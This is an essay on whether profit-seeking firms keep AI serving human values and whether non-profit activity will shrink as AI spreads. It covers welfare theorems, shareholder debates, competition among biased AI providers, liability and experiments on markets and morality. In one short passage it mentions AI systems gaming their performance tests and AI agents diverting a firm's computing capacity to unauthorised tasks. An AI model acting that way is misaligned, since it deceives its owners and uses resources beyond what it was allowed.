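# Market incentives, profit-seeking institutions and the room for non-profit activity as AI spreads

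## Profit, non-profit and the two questions AI raises

Profit-seeking firms make most of the goods and services that people in market economies buy. Charities, churches, universities, many hospitals and a fair number of ordinary businesses operate alongside them, having given up the right to pay profit to anyone. Economists have long studied why the pursuit of profit so often gives people what they want, and why some activity goes on without it. Artificial intelligence (AI) reopens these questions, because AI systems can now do much of the work that organisations used to need people for, and they increasingly help to manage firms and invest money. Will profit-seeking firms keep AI systems serving what people value, and under what conditions? And will non-profit activity decline as AI systems take over work, management and investment?

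### Who may keep the surplus

An organisation has a surplus when it takes in more than it spends. Legal forms differ mainly in who may take the surplus out and who chooses the people in charge.

In a profit-seeking firm, the owners both receive the profits and oversee the managers. Coca-Cola's shareholders, for example, receive dividends, elect the directors, and can sue directors and officers on the company's behalf. The law professors Hwang and Lund (2025) point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that shareholders have a good reason to use these rights, because overpaying executives leaves less money for dividends.

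A non-profit has no shareholders, but it may make money, although many people think otherwise. Non-profits often earn more than they spend, and some get almost all their income from trade. AAA, the American motoring association, funds its activities by selling roadside assistance. The law forbids a non-profit from paying its surplus to the people who control it, such as its members, directors or officers. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* describes this rule, the nondistribution constraint, as the defining characteristic of a non-profit. Managers may still draw salaries, sometimes large ones, but the surplus generally goes back into the work.

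A cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work in it. Its members normally have one vote each, however much capital they have put in, and any return on that capital is limited. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), still a discussion draft, keeps both rules. The members decide together whether to save the surplus, invest it or share it among themselves. The classic example is farmers, who have little bargaining power when each sells alone to one large buyer, and so set up a jointly owned business to deal with the market. In Japan, such cooperatives have a national federation, Zen-Noh.

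A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, and its shareholders may take the surplus just as Coca-Cola's may. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, which lawyers often treat as the model, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Enforcement is weak because directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%). The usual example is the outdoor clothing maker Patagonia. It sells backpacks at an estimated 50% margin and gives millions of dollars a year to protect the environment, according to Open Casebook's *Benefit Corporations* (2025). Hwang and Lund also count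 Patagonia among the businesses that non-profits run, so the for-profit and non-profit forms can overlap.

Control of a company is most clearly separate from the right to its surplus when a foundation holds control. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, known for the obesity drug Wegovy, is publicly traded but controlled by a charitable foundation. Through its investment company, the foundation holds 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Fact sheet*. It has this many votes because it holds a special class of share that carries ten votes, while an ordinary share carries one. Outside investors therefore own nearly three quarters of the company and receive most of any dividend, but the foundation has the final say on who runs it. The foundation's articles require it to keep that control.

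"Mission-driven firm" is a convenient name for any company that can pay its owners but has a charter, trustees or a controlling foundation that binds it to a further purpose. The term covers public benefit corporations, foundation-controlled companies, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Obedient AI, useful AI and a market that rewards the right things

In AI research, "alignment" usually means the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to economies, cultures and states, which it calls aligned to the degree that they satisfy what humans want, individually or collectively. A system aligned in this sense may or may not be just. Market alignment, the same idea applied to profit, is the degree to which what earns profit is also what people value.

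It can be high for one product and low for another. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee, where farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work out of self-interest and the customer reliably gets a cup. Social networks look worse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens to a user's wish for meaningful connection. The recommendation software registers it as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. By then the figures no longer reflect the original wish, and revenue can grow whether or not anybody feels more connected.

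*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two properties of AI systems that are easy to confuse with market alignment. An AI system has direct alignment, or operator alignment, when it pursues its operator's goals. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and that its price does not reflect.

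Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference. Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race because he wants fair decisions. The program picks up race anyway, from names, addresses and schools, and its recommendations are biased. Operator alignment failed because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also polarises its users' politics, and when Mark finds out he changes nothing. He got what he wanted, but society was harmed. Korinek and Balwit then vary the story so that Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The software and its effects are the same, but this version counts as a failure of operator alignment because Mark does not want those effects.

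The operator's motives therefore matter a great deal when the operator is a firm. An AI system that perfectly obeys a profit-seeking firm will pursue whatever earns the firm money within the law. Its obedience serves society if that is also what people value, but otherwise a more obedient and more capable system does more damage. Edelman and colleagues make this point when they warn that perfect alignment with an organisation's intentions can still end badly.

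Better markets would not fix AI systems that act against their owners' intentions, either. A firm can earn its money by selling what customers need and still run an AI system that games its performance tests instead of doing the work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Pinter (2026) studies AI agents that divert part of a firm's computing capacity to tasks its owner never authorised.

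O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take a more radical view in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects the growth of national output as a goal for rich countries, and they argue that aligning AI with human values means aligning the economy first. If companies build AI inside an economy that pursues endless growth, they expect the AI to pursue growth too. That worry is reasonable for AI that profit-seeking firms build and run, but the claim that the economy must come first seems too strong. Laws can forbid a profitable abuse without changing the rest of the economy, and Korinek and Balwit note that an operator who truly shared society's goals would need no outside pressure. Non-profits matter here because they might be roughly that kind of operator.

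One difficulty for all of this is that society has no single set of goals. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some seemingly modest conditions, no rule short of dictatorship can always combine individual rankings into one consistent ranking for everybody. Korinek and Balwit respond that an AI system can at least respect the rankings on which there is wide agreement, such as nearly everyone's preference for saving lives over losing them. Claims about market alignment should be similarly modest. One can say with some confidence that a market for fraudulent medicines serves people badly, but people will go on disagreeing about whether a market for luxury watches serves them well.

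### What people value and what they pay for

Firms respond to willingness to pay, the most that a buyer would give for something, which is a crude measure of value. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) illustrates this in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*. Jones is rich, already owns a good television, and would pay $1,000 for a new one that would please him only a little. Smith is poor, has no television, and would love one, but cannot spare more than $75. A shop with one set left will sell it to Jones, because Smith's offer depends on how little money he has as well as how much he wants the set.

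Equal incomes would not remove the problem, because people also misjudge what will do them good. Sunstein imagines a New Yorker who would pay a million dollars for a summer house in Aspen but then hardly use it because she would miss her friends, and another person who refuses to pay $600 for health insurance that would make her life much better. Edelman and colleagues add that a record of people's choices does not show the reasons for them. Someone who puts a career before friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure.

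Willingness to pay is still evidence of value, though its quality varies. Sunstein stresses that forcing Smith to buy a television for $200 would leave him worse off. When buyers are well informed and about equally rich, what they will pay is a good guide to what they would gain.

A usable standard for "what people value" is what they would stand by on reflection and with decent information. Equating it with what they pay for would make most markets aligned almost by definition and leave only externalities and monopolies to discuss. The opposite error is to let some wise person decide what everyone ought to want. Korinek and Balwit observe that an altruist who acts on a mistaken picture of society's preferences has become a dictator. Spending and regret are both clues to what people would stand by.

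### Measuring the room for non-profit activity

Room for non-profit activity means the resources that people and organisations can put to ends other than profit while staying solvent. To see whether it is shrinking, the obvious things to measure are the non-profit share of output, jobs and assets, and the amount of slack. Slack is whatever a person or organisation can spend on ends that do not help them survive competition. It also exists outside non-profits, for example in a profitable company that pays for a concert hall or a worker with a free evening to coach a football team.

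The measures can give different results. In a hypothetical town, the non-profits are a hospital and a college. When AI arrives, the town's output doubles and 400 of its 1,000 jobs disappear.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit output | $10m of $100m | $14m of $200m | falls from 10% to 7% |
| Non-profit jobs | 120 of 1,000 | 108 of 600 | rises from 12% to 18% |
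| Non-profit assets | $20m of $400m | $80m of $1,000m | rises from 5% to 8% |
| Slack in the whole town, against output | $15m of $100m | $20m of $200m | falls from 15% to 10% |

The factories and offices automate quickly while the hospital still needs nurses, so non-profits have a larger share of the remaining jobs and a smaller share of output. The college had invested its endowment in AI companies, whose shares rose sharply. Slack grows more slowly than output because firms must spend most of their gains on computing power to keep up with their rivals. An optimist could accurately cite the middle two rows, and a pessimist the other two. Even a single row can be read either way, since the non-profits lost twelve jobs while their share of jobs rose by half.

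Something similar happened to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2025. The assets of its investment company fell by 34%, mostly because Novo Nordisk's market value had dropped, as BioSpace reported in *Novo Holdings assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*. Yet the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records an increase in grant-giving. The foundation had much less room than a year earlier if measured by its wealth, but more if measured by its giving.

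### How the two questions connect

The economist Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, offers a way to see both questions as one problem. Buyers want particular things, such as a warm coat or good care for a parent, while sellers, insofar as they seek profit, want money from whatever product brings it in. Competition usually aligns these aims, since the seller who meets the need earns more. It can fail to do so when, for instance, a family cannot tell good care from bad, which economists call contract failure. Valentinov sees non-profits as a response to such failures that replaces the profit motive with a mission.

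On this view, non-profits matter less when markets serve human values better. If AI made profit a more reliable guide to what people value, the non-profit sector could shrink and most people would lose little. If AI instead widened the gap between what is profitable and what people value, society would depend more on non-profits, alongside governments and the law.

A greater need for non-profits does not guarantee the money to fund them, however. The same change could leave more people badly served by markets and also make donors poorer or leave hospitals with no money to spare, so that the need for non-profits grows while the room for them shrinks. Well-aligned markets could instead make people so rich that they give away more than ever, but to causes that are no longer urgent. The two questions therefore need separate answers, even though the first largely determines how much the second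 matters.

AI adds a further link between them, because an obedient AI system serves the purpose of whoever operates it. That purpose is profit if the operator is a profit-seeking firm, and patients' health if it is a hospital that keeps to its mission. The less reliably profit tracks what people value, the more it matters how many of these systems serve profit and how many serve other purposes.

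## The case that seeking profit serves people

The argument that profit leads firms to serve people is much older than AI. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their kindness. Later in the book, he described merchants who invest at home because it feels safer and put their money where it will produce the most. They think only of their own gain, but an "invisible hand" leads them to benefit society as well. Smith wrote only that a man pursuing his own interest "frequently" does more for society than he would by trying to help it, which leaves room for cases where he does less.

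The modern version starts from a single sale. People buy something only if they value it above its price, and a firm stays in business only if its prices cover its costs. So a voluntary sale normally turns resources into something worth more to the buyer than it cost to make. If a pair of windscreen wipers costs $6 to make, and a driver who would pay up to $25 buys it for $15, the driver gains $10 and the firm gains $9. Rivals limit how much the firm can keep. One can sell the same wipers for $9 and still make money, or make a pair that lasts longer. A firm that overcharges or sells bad wipers loses its customers, so even owners who want only money end up making what people want at a price not far above cost.

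Firms also use prices to decide how much to make. The essay *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* recalls a visiting American professor's observation in 1989 that foreign tourists' cars in the Soviet Union were easy to pick out because they still had windscreen wipers. Thieves stole wipers, and replacements were hard to find. Soviet factories could make them, but planners could not tell how many drivers would need, or how much bread or clothing it was worth giving up to make them. In a market, when bad weather breaks wipers, their price rises and manufacturers make more, without anyone having to work out the national demand.

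### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economists have formalized this reasoning in the first welfare theorem, according to which a perfectly competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Such an outcome is called Pareto efficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who stated an early version of the theorem in 1906. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently published the modern proofs in 1951.

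In symbols, let p be the list of market prices and xᵢ the bundle of goods that person i ends up with, so that p·xᵢ is what the bundle costs. In equilibrium, each person has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, each firm has chosen its most profitable production plan, and supply equals demand. The theorem then rules out any feasible alternative, giving each person i a bundle zᵢ, for which

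zᵢ ≿ᵢ xᵢ for everyone, and zᵢ ≻ᵢ xᵢ for at least one person.

Here ≿ᵢ means that person i likes the first bundle at least as much as the second, and ≻ᵢ that they like it more.

To prove this, suppose such an alternative existed. Anyone who prefers zᵢ must have been unable to afford it, or they would have bought it, so p·zᵢ > p·xᵢ. For anyone who likes the two bundles equally, zᵢ must cost at least as much as xᵢ, because otherwise they could have bought zᵢ and spent the rest on something that made them better off. Summing over everyone gives Σp·zᵢ > Σp·xᵢ. The alternative would therefore require firms to produce goods with a higher total value, net of inputs, than they do now. But firms already maximize profit at these prices, so no feasible plan has a higher value, and the alternative is impossible.

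The result depends on several assumptions:

- No buyer or firm is large enough to affect prices. A monopolist can earn more by producing less and charging more, and then some people go without even though they would gladly have covered the cost.
- Everything people care about has a market, and no transaction has externalities.
- Buyers know what they are getting, including any hidden defects.
- People choose consistently and pick what they prefer.
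- Everybody would always like a little more of something. Otherwise a person might hold money they had no use for, and others could have it at no loss to anyone.

No real economy meets all of these conditions. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, the outcome is generally inefficient, and a government that knows no more than anyone else could in principle improve on it. The theorem is perhaps most useful as a list of conditions to check. For AI, the first already looks doubtful, because training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it.

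The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an efficient outcome can be very unequal. If one person owned everything and the rest were starving, the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, since feeding them would leave the owner worse off. Sunstein's rich man who buys a television he hardly needs is part of an efficient outcome too. According to a second welfare theorem, which requires stricter assumptions, a government could reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. But it would have to redistribute without changing anyone's incentives to work or save, and governments lack the detailed information about individuals needed to do that.

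### Friedman, and the shareholders who care about more than money

Whether managers should ever give up profit for a good cause is a separate question from whether profit-seeking firms serve people well. Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that they should not. In his view, an executive works for the shareholders, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires, he is spending shareholders' money if profits fall, customers' money if prices rise, and workers' money if wages fall. Friedman likened this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which he considered a job for elected governments. He also doubted that executives would spend the money well, since skill at running a company does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty.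 He argued that shareholders who care about a cause can support it with their own money.

Friedman's position was less sweeping than its reputation. He did not object to a sole owner sacrificing profit, and he accepted that people might found a corporation to run a hospital or a school, in which case the manager's job is to provide that service. He also wanted companies to stay within the "rules of the game", by which he meant open competition without deception or fraud. His argument therefore relies heavily on governments to write good rules, but a company that seeks only profit will sometimes have reason to lobby for bad ones.

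In *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, Zingales traces the dispute back to at least the early 1930s, when the lawyers Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued over it in the Harvard Law Review. He and his fellow economist Oliver Hart published a reply to Friedman in 2017. They agreed that managers should serve shareholders but denied that shareholders want only money. Many people will give something up to avoid harming others, and they still care about this when they own shares.

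Hart and Zingales's main point was that profit and harm often cannot be separated. Friedman's division of labour works well if shareholders can repair the damage afterwards for no more than it would have cost the company to avoid it, but often they cannot. One of Hart and Zingales's examples was Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could donate their share of the profit to gun control, but not selling the magazines may well do more good. Similarly, if a chemical process adds $1 million to profits but poisons a river that would cost $5 million to clean, owners who want a clean river should reject the process, even though it raises the share price. Hart and Zingales proposed that shareholders vote on such questions.

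Their reply is especially persuasive for AI, because money cannot undo some of the harm an AI developer could do. If a company publishes a model that helps people build weapons, its shareholders cannot recall the copies by donating their dividends. But shareholder votes are normally counted by the number of shares, so they reflect only the ethics of people who own shares, and mostly of those who own a lot of them.

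### Will customers decide what AI values?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that customers and regulators will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own values will, assuming that researchers learn to make AI pursue the goals they intend. He expects AI to become more general gradually while companies keep selling it to customers, and a company that ignores what its customers want will lose them to one that doesn't. He therefore doubts that any system will meaningfully be the "first" general AI, and he rejects the common view that the intentions of the team that builds it will largely settle the future. If he is right, people who hope to influence AI should worry less about the character of particular executives and more about laws and the structure of the market.

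Barnett acknowledges that the cost of training favours a few large firms, that a government might take over development, and that successful developers may become rich enough to have unusual political power. These are serious concessions, because his argument depends on customers being able to leave. It also depends on customers noticing what they are getting, and it is much harder for them to tell whether a chatbot is slowly changing their politics than whether it writes good code, which they can judge easily.

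Barnett also claims that AI that does what people want will mostly serve ordinary consumption rather than moral ideals. A typical American household in 2019 devoted about 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity, and much of the rest went on things like housing, cars and food. Barnett sees aligned AI as roughly equivalent to a large increase in everyone's wealth, and he expects people to use it as they use their wealth now. Companies could build AI that works for the good of all, but few customers would buy it, just as few employers would hire someone who planned to spend the working day helping humanity in general. He warns that, just as many people dislike the suffering of farm animals but eat meat anyway, buyers might accept suffering in AI systems if it turned out that the systems could suffer and that this made them more productive.

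One objection is that people will eventually have all they want for themselves and then spend mostly on their moral aims. Barnett answers that people today are far richer than their ancestors and do not obviously give away a larger share. The 3.1% figure leaves out volunteering and the taxes that pay for public services, so it understates how much people do for strangers. Still, his prediction that people will keep spending mostly on themselves seems likely to be largely right. That would be mostly good for buyers, since most people would, on reflection, still value things like a warm house and time with their family. The danger is to those who buy nothing, such as animals and future generations.

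### Several flawed AI systems in place of one good one

Barnett assumes that each AI system does what its user wants, but competition might help even if none of them quite does. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) worked out when a user can do nearly as well with several imperfectly aligned providers as with one perfectly aligned provider. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system aims to help patients get better but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so the doctor can't rely on any one of them alone. Because each drug has only one maker, a bias towards one company's drugs is a bias against the others', and if all the companies take part, the biases cancel out when averaged across the systems.

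The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the true state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for how good it is for provider i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition requires weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

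for every action and every state. In geometric terms, the user's aims lie within a distance ε of the "convex hull" of the providers' aims, up to a constant. Nobody needs to know the weights.

Each provider first commits to a way of answering questions, much as a company releases a trained model. The user then tries the models and picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues look at equilibria, in which no provider could do better for itself by switching models while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium the user gets at least V − 2ε, where V is what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. If ε is 0.03, she gets at most 0.06 less than V. The same guarantee holds if she consults all the models at once, as long as a perfect provider could have taught her which action was best.

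Collina and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a courtroom example. A judge must convict or acquit a suspect who is guilty with probability 2/3. Only the two lawyers know the truth, and each person values the outcomes as follows.

| Verdict | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty suspect | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict an innocent suspect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty suspect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
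| Acquit an innocent suspect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, yet their scores add up exactly to the judge's. (The scale of the scores makes no difference here.)

Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge who knows only the odds will convict. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent client and half of the guilty ones. When he vouches for someone, the odds of guilt are therefore even, and in this example the judge acquits at even odds. Even with a lawyer on each side, she scores 5/3 on average, whereas she would score 2 if she knew the whole truth.

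But a prosecutor who paid attention to his rival would reveal the truth rather than stay silent, because that would get every guilty suspect convicted and raise his average from 2/3 to 4/3. The general proof is similar. If the judge is doing worse than she could, revealing the truth would raise the lawyers' combined score, so at least one of them would gain by doing so.

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had one language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 rewordings of the same instructions, and treated its ratings under the original wording as the user's values. The best weighted combination of versions had an error about 52% lower than the best single version. When they compared 100 versions against real people's film ratings, the reduction was more than 70%. A plain average did worse on films than the best single version, so the weights matter. These tests show that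 useful combinations can exist, but rewordings of one prompt are a poor stand-in for rival companies. The researchers also simulated competition with up to six providers. The user never did worse than the guarantee, and in most cases having two providers instead of one helped a good deal.

The condition fails when the providers share a bias. If the best treatment is exercise, which no drug company sells, all of the doctor's AI systems are biased against recommending it, and no average of their advice removes that bias. AI companies that all earn more when people spend longer talking to chatbots would have the same problem. Adding more companies helps only if they want different things, and there is some reason to doubt they will. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites work by Raghavan in which competing AI models come to produce similar content, although stronger competition can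 counteract this. The guarantee also assumes that users can judge correctly which model serves them best. And the providers in the theory care only about what the user does, so the theory leaves out the subscription fees and advertising that real companies depend on.

The original result also covers only one user, or many users who all want the same thing. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends it to users who want different things. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition protects every user, because a provider can win over one badly served person without changing anything for the rest. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose each of two providers wants to inform one of two users but cares twice as much about keeping the other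 uninformed. With a single model for both users, each provider prefers to reveal nothing, and neither user learns anything useful. Preventing this requires a stronger condition, roughly that some of the providers already want what is good for their users.

Personalisation is risky because a company that knows its users well can exploit each of them separately. Collina and colleagues point out that earlier work found such exploitation when there is only one provider. On their account, competition makes personalisation safe, which is a reason to worry about any market where one company knows far more about its users than its rivals do.

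### Selling safety

Some people who work on AI safety want to make it a profitable business. Most organisations in the field are non-profits that depend on a few donors. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, and that money stopped at once when the fund collapsed in 2022. A firm that sells safety testing or monitoring could raise far more from investors, and would find out quickly whether anyone wanted its product. Cybersecurity is the hopeful precedent. As break-ins cost companies more, they began to spend heavily on prevention, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it.

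The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a company that suffers a break-in bears much of the cost itself. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that the public typically bears the cost of AI harms such as deceptive marketing and disinformation, and the companies responsible may have to pay only if a court finds them liable. Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million safeguard would prevent it. A company that expects to pay for all the harm faces an expected cost of $10 million and buys the safeguard. If victims can recover only a fifth of their losses, the expected cost falls to $2 million, and the company can expect to save money by not buying the safeguard.

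Legal pressure changes what companies do. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI first answered journalists with an automated insult, then restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. But liability can be hard to establish. When the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use.

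Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so a company worth $5 billion has little more to fear from a $500 billion disaster than from a $5 billion one. Compulsory insurance might help somewhat, since insurers with their own money at stake would have a reason to demand precautions, but insurers can go bankrupt too. The market for safety is therefore likely to work best for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for somebody to pay for. For catastrophes, governments would probably have to require precautions directly, and safety firms could then make money by supplying them.

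## Where profit and human values come apart

Economists have described ways a firm can make money without serving people, and five of them matter for AI. A sale can harm people who are not part of it. Buyers may be unable to judge what they are buying, or may have no other seller to turn to. Sellers can change what their customers want. Markets also respond more to the wishes of rich people than to those of poor people.

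### Five gaps and five products

Voice-cloning software creates externalities because it can harm people who neither buy nor sell it. The same subscription that gives an audiobook publisher a cheap narrator lets a fraudster phone a pensioner in her grandson's voice. The software company earns the same from both customers, and the pensioner's loss doesn't appear in its accounts. The company could check who its customers are, but checks cost money and put off some honest buyers.

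Users of a medical chatbot can judge its speed and manners, but they rarely find out whether its advice was right. Suppose a careful app costs $15 per user a month to run, because doctors review its answers, and a careless one costs $4. Users would pay $20 for the first and $6 for the second if they could tell them apart. They can't, so if half the apps are careful, they will pay about $13 for either. Careful companies then lose $2 per user and close. Once users realise that only careless apps remain, the price drops to $6, and nobody can buy a careful app, even though it was worth $5 more to users than it cost to run. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars. Brand names and licences can reduce this kind of contract failure.

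Market power is a seller's ability to charge more or offer less without losing its customers. If an AI assistant has handled a law firm's files for three years, switching to a rival might cost the firm $300,000 in lost time and mistakes. The supplier could then overcharge the firm by nearly that much before the firm had a reason to leave. Before signing, while several suppliers still want its business, a buyer who anticipates this can insist on the right to export its records.

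Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or partner, can change what their users want. Suppose a lonely man signs up for half an hour of company in the evening. Six months later he wants four hours, and his old friends bore him. He would now pay more for the app, so by the usual measure it has become more valuable. Whether it has done him good depends on whether he would endorse the change on reflection, which sales figures don't measure. Advertisers have always tried to change what people want, but a chatbot can adapt to one person and learn from each reply.

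The last gap comes from unequal wealth. Suppose a company with an AI system that designs drugs could work on either baldness or a parasitic disease. If a million men would each pay $500 for a baldness cure, that market is worth $500 million. If 40 million poor farmers could each pay $5 for the parasite drug, that market is worth only $200 million, even though the drug might save their lives. If each drug cost $300 million to develop, the company would make only the baldness drug. If AI cut that cost to $150 million, both drugs would be profitable.

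More competition would help the law firm but do little for the pensioner or the farmers. It might make things worse for the lonely man, since rival apps would compete for his time in the evenings.

### A catastrophe as an externality

Externalities become harder to correct as they spread. A bakery with noisy ovens can placate its neighbours with free bread. Smoke over a whole city requires a law, and most rich cities have passed one. Pollution that crosses borders requires treaties, and if the damage comes decades later, the politicians who would have to impose the costs will have retired by then. An AI catastrophe could have all of these features, and experts also disagree about whether it will happen.

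Suppose a developer can release a powerful model now or spend another year making it safer. Releasing it now earns the owners an extra $20 billion and gives customers an extra $30 billion in benefits. It also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The company is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in the disaster.

| | Developer | Everyone, including the developer |
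|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $20bn | $50bn |
| Loss in a disaster | $500bn | $100,000bn |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $0.5bn | $100bn |
| Net result | gain of $19.5bn | loss of $50bn |

A developer that counts only its own money will release the model unless the added risk exceeds 4%, but society as a whole should object once it exceeds 0.05%. Between those thresholds, releasing the model is profitable for the developer but bad for society. Real owners have families and consciences, so they would probably stop well short of 4%, but the gap is wide enough that they could still easily make bad decisions. The result also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Someone who puts the added risk at one in 100,000 should want the model released, because the expected loss is then only $1 billion.

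Competition makes restraint harder. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a developer that waits gives up its $20 billion and barely reduces the risk. An employee with doubts can tell herself that someone nearly as good would replace her. Every company might prefer that all of them wait, yet none does. One possible answer is to let AI companies agree to slow down together, which competition law normally discourages. But a cartel of AI developers could overcharge its customers and might become too powerful for any government to control.

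### Does trading make people behave worse?

"Somebody else would do it anyway" is an old excuse in business, and experimenters have tried to find out whether markets encourage people to use it. The best-known attempt is by Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, who asked people in Bonn to choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The choice was real. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas, and the experimenters killed or spared mice according to their decisions. (The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, so each refusal saved one.)

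Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money. Among sellers in the pairs, 72% accepted €10 or less, and in a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76% did. Prices also fell steeply in the larger market. When the choice had no moral stakes, people behaved much the same whether they traded or decided alone.

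The comparison was flawed because the people who decided alone did so once, whereas the traders played ten rounds and Falk and Szech classified each by the lowest price they would accept in any round. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Participants in Zurich could take money for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the share of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

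| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Trading in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made no detectable difference. In the ten-round group outside the market, about 40% of people named the same price every time. The others changed their price between rounds, and their lowest prices made them look much more selfish than people who had decided only once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have felt like permission for a selfish one in the next.

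This does not show that markets in general are harmless, because in both experiments a trader who refused to deal could usually save the mouse or the operation. In many real markets a refusal achieves nothing, because somebody else makes the sale. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, had five buyers and five sellers trade, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When everyone could trade only one unit, 16% of participants tried to trade for a tiny profit, compared with 32% when everyone could trade three. When any single trader could supply the whole market, so that nobody's refusal made a difference, the figure was 83%.

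The people in the last group still thought the trades were wrong, rating them about as inappropriate as participants in the other markets did, but they made them anyway. Ziegler and colleagues found much the same result when they grouped people with similar, middling scruples, so it was not due to a few callous people making most of the trades. The researchers also had their comparison group repeat its decisions, which answers the main criticism of Falk and Szech.

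An AI developer that expects its rivals to fill any gap it leaves is in a similar position to those traders. But only a few companies can build leading models, so each is harder to replace than a participant in that experiment, and the excuse that someone else would step in is weaker.

Buyers sometimes pay to avoid doing harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up a market in which firms could make a cheap product that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that did not. Many Swiss participants kept buying and selling the harmless product at a higher price, even when more sellers competed. Chinese participants traded the harmful one more often, although they had shown just as much concern for others outside the market. The market did have some effect on the Swiss consumers, who chose the fair option 14 percentage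 points less often there than when deciding individually, according to Ziegler and colleagues. According to an entry of the same name in the database of FORRT, an open-science group, a 2019 replication succeeded, and it mattered only slightly whether the harm was concentrated or spread out.

Because results depend so much on study design, the broadest evidence probably deserves the most weight. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects morality, and ran 45 of them on 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.086 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the competing group would behave less morally than one from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. Four designs showed clear harm and one showed a clear benefit. The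 half of the designs that the researchers had rated more highly showed no reliable effect.

So competition does not seem to corrupt people much in general, but Ziegler and colleagues' result suggests the danger is greatest when people believe, rightly or wrongly, that their own restraint is pointless.

### What competition does to an ethical firm

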